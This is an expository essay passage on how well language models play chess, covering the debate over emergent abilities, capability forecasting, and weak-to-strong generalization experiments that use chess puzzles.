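A model that continues games as people would should also be good at predicting human moves. GPT-3.5 matched 53.7% of them in Monroe and colleagues' comparison, more than Maia-2 did. As recently as May 2026, *UniMaia*, a project on steering human-like chess networks with language, used gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as one of its comparison models and described it as strong at chess "when prompted appropriately".

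### Why most other models played badly

More than a year after the discovery, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct still stood out. In November 2024, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight tested a range of language models against Stockfish at its lowest setting. According to Dataconomy (2024), a three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 lost all 50 of its games. Much larger open models, including Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion, also played poorly.

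The open models lost because they chose bad moves, not because they made illegal ones. According to Dynomight's description of the method, quoted in a reader's comment on Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models*, the open models could choose only from the legal moves in each position. OpenAI's models didn't allow this restriction, so they got up to ten attempts to produce a legal move, after which the program picked one at random.

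#### Chess games in the training data

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI's models had learned from more or better chess games. In an appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023), OpenAI disclosed that the data for GPT-4's pretraining, in which the model learned to predict text, included chess games in PGN, and that "only games with players of Elo 1800 or higher were included in pretraining". In *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, Willison (2024) says he thinks this explains why no other company's models had shown any talent for chess.

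The passage doesn't give the number of games, the source of the ratings, or whether both players had to be rated at least 1800. It is also about GPT-4, not gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The earlier model may well have learned from a similar collection, but the passage doesn't confirm this. If the model did learn from such games, its rating of about 1750 would put it close to the weakest players in its data and below most of the players it learned from, as far as ratings from different pools can be compared.

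The results for text-davinci-003 also suggest that training data mattered. It too was a completion model and could continue a PGN record, but it made an illegal move in 72 of its 73 games, which lasted only 12 moves on average.

A more specific guess in Slatton's thread is that a chess test, added six months earlier to OpenAI's public collection of tests for its models, could have given the company a reason to improve their chess. But GPT-4 came out the same month the test was added, so its chess games must have been in the training data before then.

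#### Chat training

GPT-4 had learned from strong players' games and still played badly in Acher's tests, so training data can't be the whole explanation. Acher concluded that training GPT-4 for chat was probably the main cause of its bad play.

A remark by Boris Power, who worked at OpenAI, fits this view. He gave a rating of about 1800, which Slatton took to be for GPT-4 before its chat training. If that is right, the chat version in Acher's tests was about 500 points weaker. But Power said he didn't think OpenAI had published anything on the subject, so nobody outside the company could check the figure.

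Acher's comparison can't isolate the effect of chat training. GPT-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct may have been trained on different chess data, as he acknowledges, and he had to give them different prompts. When he gave the chat models a PGN record to continue, they tended to write explanations instead of moves, so he told GPT-4 to act as a grandmaster and sent it the moves as a series of messages.

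#### The form of the prompt

GPT-4's chat training might have damaged its chess skill, or the skill might have survived but not shown up in conversation. Dynomight's follow-up experiments support the second possibility for a later chat model, GPT-4o. Willison reports that the two most helpful prompt changes were giving the model three examples of a move list followed by a valid next move, and having it repeat all the game's moves before adding its own. With prompts like these, GPT-4o played almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

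Three examples are far too few to teach a model chess, so GPT-4o must already have had most of the skill it showed. Elicitation is the search for a prompt or form of training that brings out such an ability. Repeating the moves may have worked because it recreated a game record inside the model's reply, so the next thing to write was the next move, as in the records the model learned from.

However, GPT-4o may have been better at chess than GPT-4 to begin with. *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024) gave several models the same 1,000 puzzles, with each position described in a short line of text. GPT-4o solved 50.1% of them, GPT-4 solved 19.5%, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus solved 7.2%. Dynomight's result therefore doesn't show that the right prompt would have made GPT-4 play equally well.

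Together, the tests suggest that language models of this period needed many good games in their training data to play well, and that a chat prompt could keep a model from using much of what it had learned. They don't show how much skill, if any, models lost through chat training.

### From random opponents to rated engines

LLM Chess, a benchmark for language models, began in 2024 by testing them against a program that picks legal moves at random. Saplin, who started the project, reported that none of the first models he tested won a game, although they could ask for a list of legal moves. He concluded that the models were worse than random, because a random player with the white pieces beats another random player in 10.5% of games.

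This seems to contradict Acher's result, in which gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct won 44 of the 45 games it played against a random player without an illegal move. But *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tests chat models and doesn't use game records. The model starts a new conversation before each move and can ask to see the board or the legal moves, but it receives no history of the game. It loses if it fails three times in a row to give a valid response or uses ten turns of conversation without moving. A game ends in a draw after 100 moves by each side.

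They tested two kinds of model. Reasoning models have had training to work through a problem at length before answering, while the others answer more directly. Each model played 30 games against the random player, with these results:

| Model | Won | Drawn | Lost by checkmate | Lost through invalid responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (medium reasoning effort) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 60.0% |
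| GPT-4o | 3.3% | 90.0% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Average of the reasoning models | 45.4% | 30.2% | 0% | 24.4% |
| Average of the other models | 0.7% | 24.6% | 2.8% | 71.9% |

In LLM Chess, GPT-4o never lost through invalid responses, but it won only one of its 30 games, and most of the others ran to the move limit. In Dynomight's experiments, GPT-4o, perhaps in another version, had played almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. LLM Chess gave it a diagram and a list of legal moves, while Dynomight had it continue a game record, which is much closer to how chess games appear in a language model's training data.

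The reasoning models improved by up to 20% when they moved from low to high reasoning effort. They can consider several moves and the likely replies before choosing, which is a form of search in words. Their results therefore reflect this search as well as what they learned from other people's games.

Kolasani and colleagues then matched the best models against Komodo Dragon, an engine with adjustable strength. Its lowest level has a chess.com rating of about 250, and each further level adds 125 points. The highest-rated model was o3 at low effort, with a rating of 758, slightly above the site's average player. Newer models soon did better. In a September 2025 update to *Can LLMs Play Chess?*, Saplin wrote that GPT-5 could beat an average chess.com player.

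### Why the 2026 ratings disagree

Two leaderboards from 2026 give the same language model very different chess ratings. *ChessBench* (2026), a summary of one benchmark's results that the language model Claude wrote in July, ranks Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 1149 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 second with 1119. But Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 1869 on the reasoning section of the AI Chess Leaderboard in April. An earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, led that leaderboard's "continuation" section with 1810.

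The same Gemini model therefore has two ratings 720 points apart. If both were on the same scale, a player with the higher rating would score about 98% against a player with the lower one. The difference must come largely from how the benchmarks test and rate the models.

One possible cause is that the ratings come from different pools of players. Ratings on the *LLM Chess Leaderboard*, for example, depend on how chess.com rates Dragon, and a benchmark with other opponents could give the same model a very different rating.

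Illegal moves also lower ratings when they count as losses. ChessBench measures a model's "coherence" by multiplying the share of its moves that are legal by the share of its games with no illegal moves. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scores 0.81, so at most 19% of its games contain an illegal move. A model that would otherwise take 75% of the points has a lead of about 190 rating points over its opponents. If it forfeited 19% of its games at random, its score would fall to 61% and its lead to about 75. That is a drop of around 115 points, far less than 720.

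GPT-5.4 had the highest coherence score, 0.915, but ranked fourth by rating. Playing legally and playing well are related but separate skills, as they were for Othello-GPT.

The prompt may have a larger effect. GPT-4o's results suggest that a model can play far better from a game record than from a diagram, at least when it answers without long reasoning. Judging by its name, the AI Chess Leaderboard's continuation section seems to ask models to continue a record, much as Slatton did in 2023. If so, the approach still works well on newer models, and the leader's rating of 1810 is close to Slatton's estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, though again on a different scale.

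Limits on computing can also decide games. In *LLMs and path autonomy*, Sereda had GPT-5.5 play two games against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with the board position and all previous moves in the prompt. GPT-5.5 won the first in 39 moves. In the second, it used up its text allowance partway through, the program made random moves for it from then on, and it lost. The 1–1 score gives little idea of which model plays better chess. Both games also began with the same ten moves by each side, so they were not fully independent.

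A chess column in The Spectator describes a similar lack of variety in games between language models. Almost all the games began with the Sicilian Defence, probably because people write about it so much. The column calls the play "woeful" but notes that most games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves.

#### Do the models lose track of the board?

The ChessBench summary argues that language models play badly because they fail to keep an accurate internal model of the board. Its main evidence is that giving one of Anthropic's Claude Opus models a list of legal moves raised the share of its moves that were legal from 8% to 73%. Working out which moves were legal was clearly a large part of that model's difficulty, but 27% of its moves were illegal even with the list. A model can copy a move from a list without knowing where the pieces are, so these errors probably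 have another cause, such as failing to follow the instructions.

The summary goes further and attributes the problem to the models' architecture rather than a lack of data. Earlier results make that hard to accept. Chess-GPT, a much smaller network, learned to keep an accurate internal representation of the board from move records alone. In Acher's tests, 99.7% of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's moves against Stockfish were legal. Language models can therefore keep track of a chess game, although a chat model may fail to do so with some prompts.

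### Learning from games in the prompt

All of these models learned chess during training, when each example slightly changed the numbers inside the network. Examples in a language model's prompt can also influence what it writes, without changing those numbers. A model given examples this way is more like a spectator who watches some games and then plays, because a prompt can hold hundreds of games but not millions.

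*LMAct* (Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues, 2024) tested how well language models imitate an expert in this way. The tasks were chess, tic-tac-toe, Atari games, grid-world navigation, crosswords and controlling a simulated cheetah. In each task, the prompt contained from zero to 512 complete demonstration episodes, such as whole games, and could be up to a million tokens long. The eight models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

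Across the tasks, the models rarely reached the expert's level, and adding demonstrations often had little effect. Some models improved steadily with more demonstrations, but only on a few tasks. All eight models date from 2024, so the results may not hold for current ones.

Dynomight, by contrast, found that three examples greatly improved GPT-4o's chess. The two results are compatible if examples in a prompt mainly show a model what kind of answer to give. A few examples are enough for that, and hundreds more add little. To play better chess than its training allows, the model would have to learn new things about the game from the demonstrations, which is much harder.

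The LMAct prompts may also contain too few games. Chess-GPT learned from 16 million games, about 31,000 times as many as the largest LMAct prompt could include. Maia4All needed only 20 games to imitate a new player, but it started from a network already trained on human games.

Chess is also a poor test of whether a language model can learn rules from a prompt, because the model has already seen so much chess in training. If it makes legal moves after reading 512 games, it may have already known the rules. A game invented after the model was trained would be a better test, because the model could only learn its rules from the games in the prompt.

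## Why such gains can come as a surprise

A learner's ability can surprise its builders and testers in two ways. Its score on some test may stay near zero through most of training, or across several sizes of model, and then rise steeply. Or the ability may already be there, but nobody has tried the test or prompt that would reveal it. The chess skill of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct surprised people in this second way when outsiders discovered it after the model's release. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) distinguishes these two cases among the things researchers call "emergence", along with internal world models such as Othello-GPT's representation of the board. More careful measurement can make a sudden rise less surprising, but it won't reveal an ability nobody thought to test.

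### Steady progress per move, sudden progress per game

Suppose a learner makes 40 moves in a game, and each move is legal with probability p, whatever happened on the others. The whole game is then legal with probability p^40:

| Chance that a move is legal | Average illegal moves per game | Chance that the whole game is legal |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 1.5% |
| 95% | 2 | 13% |
| 99% | 0.4 | 67% |
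| 99.9% | 0.04 | 96% |

When a learner's share of legal moves rises from 90% to 95%, the share of 40-move games it would finish without an illegal move rises by 11 percentage points. The smaller improvement from 95% to 99% adds 54 points. A tester who records only whether the learner got through a game legally would see almost no progress for a long time and then a leap, even if the learner had been improving steadily. Small differences still matter above 99%. Chess-GPT's two versions made legal moves 99.6% and 99.8% of the time, so they would finish about 85% and 92% of 40-move games without an illegal move.

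Testing on only a few games makes the improvement look more sudden. A learner that makes legal moves 90% of the time completes about one game in 68 without an illegal move. A tester who runs 20 games has a 74% chance of seeing no fully legal game, and may conclude that the learner can't play one.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to long tasks in general. To have a 50% chance of getting through 40 moves without an error, a learner needs to be right on 98.3% of moves. For the same chance over 80 moves it needs 99.1%, and over 160 moves 99.6%. Each doubling requires about half the improvement of the one before, so accuracy per step can rise more and more slowly while the length of task a model can complete keeps growing exponentially.

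The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* finds that language models' accuracy changes over a long task. Suppose a learner makes 40 illegal moves in 100 games, and the program prompts it for another move each time. If those errors were spread at random, about 67 games would have no illegal moves, but if they all fell in ten games with unusual positions, 90 would have none.

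Gains can also come as a surprise when testers check too rarely. AlphaZero went from random play to beating Stockfish in four hours, so a daily check would have missed everything in between.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a test of short arithmetic problems, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then did much better. Google's LaMDA made a similar jump at 68 billion. Extending the trend from the smaller models could not have predicted these scores.

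They also described a case in which experts drew the wrong lesson from a failure. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its creators thought its design might be to blame and suggested trying another. Google's PaLM later beat guessing without that change, when it was scaled up to 540 billion parameters.

Wei and colleagues recognized that the scoring might explain some of the jumps. If an answer earns credit only when every character is right, the score hides gradual progress until the model is nearly perfect. On six of the tasks, cross-entropy loss was already improving in small models whose scores were still close to chance. But they considered this explanation incomplete, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tasks.

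Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo put much more weight on the scoring in their 2023 paper, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* In their model, the chance of getting one token right rises smoothly with a network's size, and the chance of getting all L tokens of an answer right is that number to the power L. This is the same calculation as for legal games, with tokens in place of moves. It assumes that tokens are independent, which they acknowledge is not really true, but the curves still resemble the published jumps.

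"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, and the sudden jump became a gradual improvement. With more test questions, even the smallest models got more answers exactly right than expected by chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only when the option the model rates most likely is correct.

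A chess puzzle shows how the second rule can produce a jump. Suppose a learner gives a tempting wrong move a probability of 50% and the best move 10%. With more training, the best move rises to 20%, 30% and then 40%, while the wrong move falls to 45%. The learner still ranks the wrong move first, so it scores zero on the puzzle. Another small gain puts the best move ahead and raises the score to one. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored LaMDA by the probabilities it gave to the options, its jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared.

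Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". According to Quanta Magazine, other scientists replied that the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

A bend in a curve can still matter even when rescoring explains it. If a program forfeits at its first illegal move, its opponents will care about the share of games it completes, and that share does rise steeply. The per-move figure is useful because it lets the tester see the rise coming earlier.

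### Jumps that better scoring does not remove

Some jumps remain when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' scores on two large sets of multiple-choice questions during training. The scores began to rise only after the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain point. The rise began at the same point when the researchers measured the probability the models gave to the correct answer instead of counting right and wrong choices.

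Luck in training partly explains why gains can seem sudden. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks to add numbers, using hundreds of random starting points (seeds). The networks trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. Networks of the same size fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The share that succeeded rose gradually with network size. A researcher who trains only one network of each size may therefore see a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on which group each network falls into.

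The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so the scoring had not created them. The split did appear abruptly, however. No network below a minimum size succeeded with any seed, and this minimum was well below the size at which most networks succeeded. The experiment showed both sudden jumps and gradual change, which may be why each side of the dispute could find support.

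*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes inside a network at such a moment. The study used Pythia, a family of open language models with saved copies from throughout training, and covered five model sizes, with ten training runs per size that differed in their random seed. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. All the networks with 160 million or 410 million parameters learned it, but some of the smaller ones never did. The networks that learned it did so at unpredictable times, though larger ones were earlier on average.

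The probability of the correct answer stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. This coincided with changes in the network's attention heads, the parts that select which earlier tokens to use. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump and put them into the copy from just before it, which recovered most of the improvement. This is good evidence of a real change, but it comes from small models and simple tasks. The jump also took place within about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so closer observation might show a short climb.

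### Can anyone see a jump coming?

Results from small models often fail to predict how large ones will perform. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tests and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, results jumped, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse as models improved. Results on the same test could also follow different patterns in two studies because of details such as the number of answer options.

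Part of the problem may be careless work with small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found no visible trend in the pretraining loss when they tried only four training settings for each model size. With 256 settings, an accurate trend appeared, even for models as small as four million parameters. They also rely on an earlier finding that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they learned from the same data. Researchers can therefore compare such models by their loss, but a forecast of the loss still doesn't show which abilities a model with that loss will have.

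Signs inside the network may give better warning. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random seeds. He predicted when each would learn induction, the ability to continue a pattern seen earlier in the text, from the formation of an attention head that looks at the previous token. Induction needs such a head. The models formed these heads in almost the same order as they learned induction (a rank correlation of 0.977), and the warning typically came about 15% of the training run in advance.

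In another test, Howe blocked the ability but gave the networks a different reason to form the same head. The signal raised a false alarm in all ten runs, while a more specific combination of signs raised none. The method works only for abilities whose precursors researchers already know, and Howe tested it only on small models. Playing chess well depends on many skills, so one early sign is unlikely to be enough.

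*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) uses fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task, to predict when an ability will emerge. Fine-tuning makes the ability appear in models that would otherwise be too weak to show it. By measuring how far this moves the point of emergence, the researchers could predict when the ability would appear without fine-tuning, even when that took up to four times as much computing as their models had used. They don't know why fine-tuning has this effect. It might speed up a change inside the model or bring out an ability that was already there.

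Researchers have not settled how much such methods can achieve. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that how tests are scored explains part of many reported jumps but that other jumps are real, and it lists forecasting from small models as an open problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes disagreement over how unpredictable the jumps are. Its examples include models suddenly getting much better at adding large numbers when people prompted them to work step by step. That improvement came from a change in the prompt, so the models already had an ability that testers had failed to bring out.

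### Weak teachers and strong students

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used chess puzzles to test how much a poor teacher can bring out of a capable model. They wanted to know whether people will be able to supervise future AI systems more capable than themselves, so they used a weak model in place of the people and a stronger one in place of the future system. All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing as pretraining the smallest.

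The researchers first trained a weak model on 50,000 Lichess puzzles with the correct answers. This supervisor then gave its most likely answer to another 50,000 puzzles. The strong model, called the student, trained on those answers, including the wrong ones. To estimate the best the strong model could do, they trained another copy of it on correct answers. They tested each model on 5,000 more puzzles. The prompt was the record of the game up to the puzzle, and only the first move of the solution counted.

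Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

share recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor solves 40% of the puzzles, the student 50% and the copy trained on correct answers 70%, the student has recovered 10 of a possible 30 points, or 33%. It would have recovered 0% if it had only matched its supervisor and 100% if it had matched the copy.

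In chess, the share could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. For any given supervisor, a larger student recovered a smaller share. Part of that decline would occur even if larger students did no worse, because the ceiling rises with size. If the ceiling in the example rose to 80% and the student stayed at 50%, the share would fall to 25%. But the students' accuracy also levelled off as they grew, so the larger ones were not using their extra ability.

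Burns and colleagues got better results by training in stages. The supervisor taught a slightly larger model, which taught a larger one, which taught the final student. Each stage used 50,000 new puzzles. With this method, accuracy kept rising with the size of the student.

Other tasks followed different patterns. On 22 sets of language questions, larger students recovered a larger share, often more than half. On a third task, predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

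### Did the student learn chess or show what it knew?

The student may have beaten its supervisor by using chess skill it already had, not by discovering better chess in the supervisor's answers. Its pretraining data included games by players rated 1800 or higher, and Burns and colleagues describe the supervisor's job as elicitation rather than teaching.

The strongest evidence for this is that the same models already did well on the puzzles before any puzzle training, when given only the game record, and larger models did better. Some strong students that learned from much weaker supervisors solved fewer puzzles than they would have with no extra training. In those cases, the training had hidden some of the model's ability, so a tester who saw only the trained student would have underestimated it.

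A related experiment trained models on correct answers to easy puzzles only. The models got better at easy puzzles and at some much harder than those in training, often up to a rating of 1500 or more. On puzzles rated above 2000, they did no better than before, and sometimes slightly worse. We would expect this if the training mainly taught them to look for the best move instead of the move a person would play. The models either lacked the knowledge needed for the hardest puzzles or had it but still didn't use it.

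Across the three kinds of task, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some errors. Larger students copied fewer errors. Burns and colleagues suggest that another model's errors may be hard for strong models to imitate, at least with limited data. With unlimited data, a student that matched every answer would be exactly as accurate as its supervisor.

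When a student learns from a single supervisor, there are no other demonstrators to outweigh the supervisor's mistakes, as there are with ChessFormer. The student has to rely instead on its own knowledge or on patterns it finds in the supervisor's correct answers.

Burns and colleagues warn that pretraining on human work may make their results look too good, because a future system's most advanced abilities may not resemble anything in its data. As a partial check, they used labels from an old image classifier, AlexNet, to train a simple "student" classifier. The student used the features of a newer vision network that had trained on images without labels. AlexNet was right on 56.6% of test images and the student on 64.2%. The same simple classifier trained on correct labels scored 74.9%, so the student closed 41.5% of the gap between AlexNet and that score. The student can't have been repeating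 labels from pretraining, though its features may already have grouped similar objects together.

*Trust Functions* (2026) returned to Lichess puzzles with openly available models. A Qwen3 teacher with 0.6 billion parameters scored only 6.9. Qwen3 students trained on its unfiltered answers scored higher as they got larger, from 10.6 at the teacher's size to 38.1 at 14 billion parameters. An OLMo2 teacher scored far higher, at 28.5, yet its 13-billion-parameter student reached only 38.3. The two families differ in other ways, but the similar results suggest that the student's own knowledge mattered more than the quality of the teaching.

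The main purpose of *Trust Functions* was to select answers worth learning from. A separate model, trained on puzzles with known solutions, estimated which of the teacher's answers to trust, and the students trained only on the trusted answers. The Qwen3 students did about as well as students trained on correct answers, and often better, while the OLMo2 students still fell short. This differs from learning from a weak teacher alone, because the separate model adds information from correct solutions.

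None of these experiments fully separates learning from elicitation. The puzzle results suggest that most of the gain came from elicitation, since the models had already seen so much chess. Either way, testers could infer little about the student's ability from the supervisor's score.

### Are the demonstrators a ceiling?

These results support an argument against using the demonstrators' skill as an upper limit when testing what an AI system can do:

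1. A copy has to stay at or below its best demonstrator only under special conditions, such as those in Zhang and colleagues' proof about perfect copies playing at a temperature of 1.
2. Builders often depart from those conditions. They lower the temperature, start with a model that has learned from other data, or let the learner practise.
3. A poor test result doesn't prove that an ability is missing. Wei and colleagues think it likely that nobody knows the full range of tasks that language models can do when prompted.
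4. Nobody can yet forecast reliably when a new ability will appear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a problem for planning, because a system may suddenly acquire an ability of strategic importance.

Testers therefore need to measure the system itself, using several prompts and, if users could train it further, after further training. This doesn't mean that learners usually beat their demonstrators, and VideoWorld and DeepMind's searchless network didn't. A demonstrator's level may still be a sensible first guess at the learner's, but it is not a safety limit.

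One serious reply is that few other fields offer feedback as exact and easy to get as the results of AlphaGo Zero's games. Burns and colleagues similarly argue that people will not be able to judge reliably whether a million lines of very complicated code do what the user wanted. Their student models also did worst at predicting people's preferences, where no exact answer exists, although the researchers don't know if that was the reason.

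This is a good reason not to expect AlphaZero's rate of progress in medicine or law. It is a weaker reason in fields where a computer can check the work, such as programming tasks with reliable tests. It also applies only to improvement through practice. ChessFormer received no feedback on its moves, and the prompts that revealed GPT-4o's chess skill gave it no new information about who was winning.

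In another reply, Zhang and colleagues say of their own result that averaging out errors can improve a learner only up to a point. Burns and colleagues raise a similar concern that a student can easily learn to copy systematic errors.

A variation on the 40-move game shows that a copy can be limited by its demonstrators' mistakes and still play far better than any of them. Suppose every demonstrator blunders on 5% of moves. On 1% of moves they all make the same mistake, and on the other 4% their mistakes are scattered. A copy that always plays the most popular move makes only the shared mistakes, so its chance of getting through 40 moves without a blunder is 67%, compared with 13% for each demonstrator. Adding a million more players with the same habits wouldn't raise it further. The limit depends on how many mistakes the players share, which their ratings don't reveal.

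Exact feedback helps testers as well as learners. In chess, testers can train a copy of a model on correct answers to measure how much ability the original had not shown, as Burns and colleagues did to find their performance ceiling. Where nobody can check the answers, it is harder for a learner to surpass the people it learned from, but also harder for testers to notice if it does.
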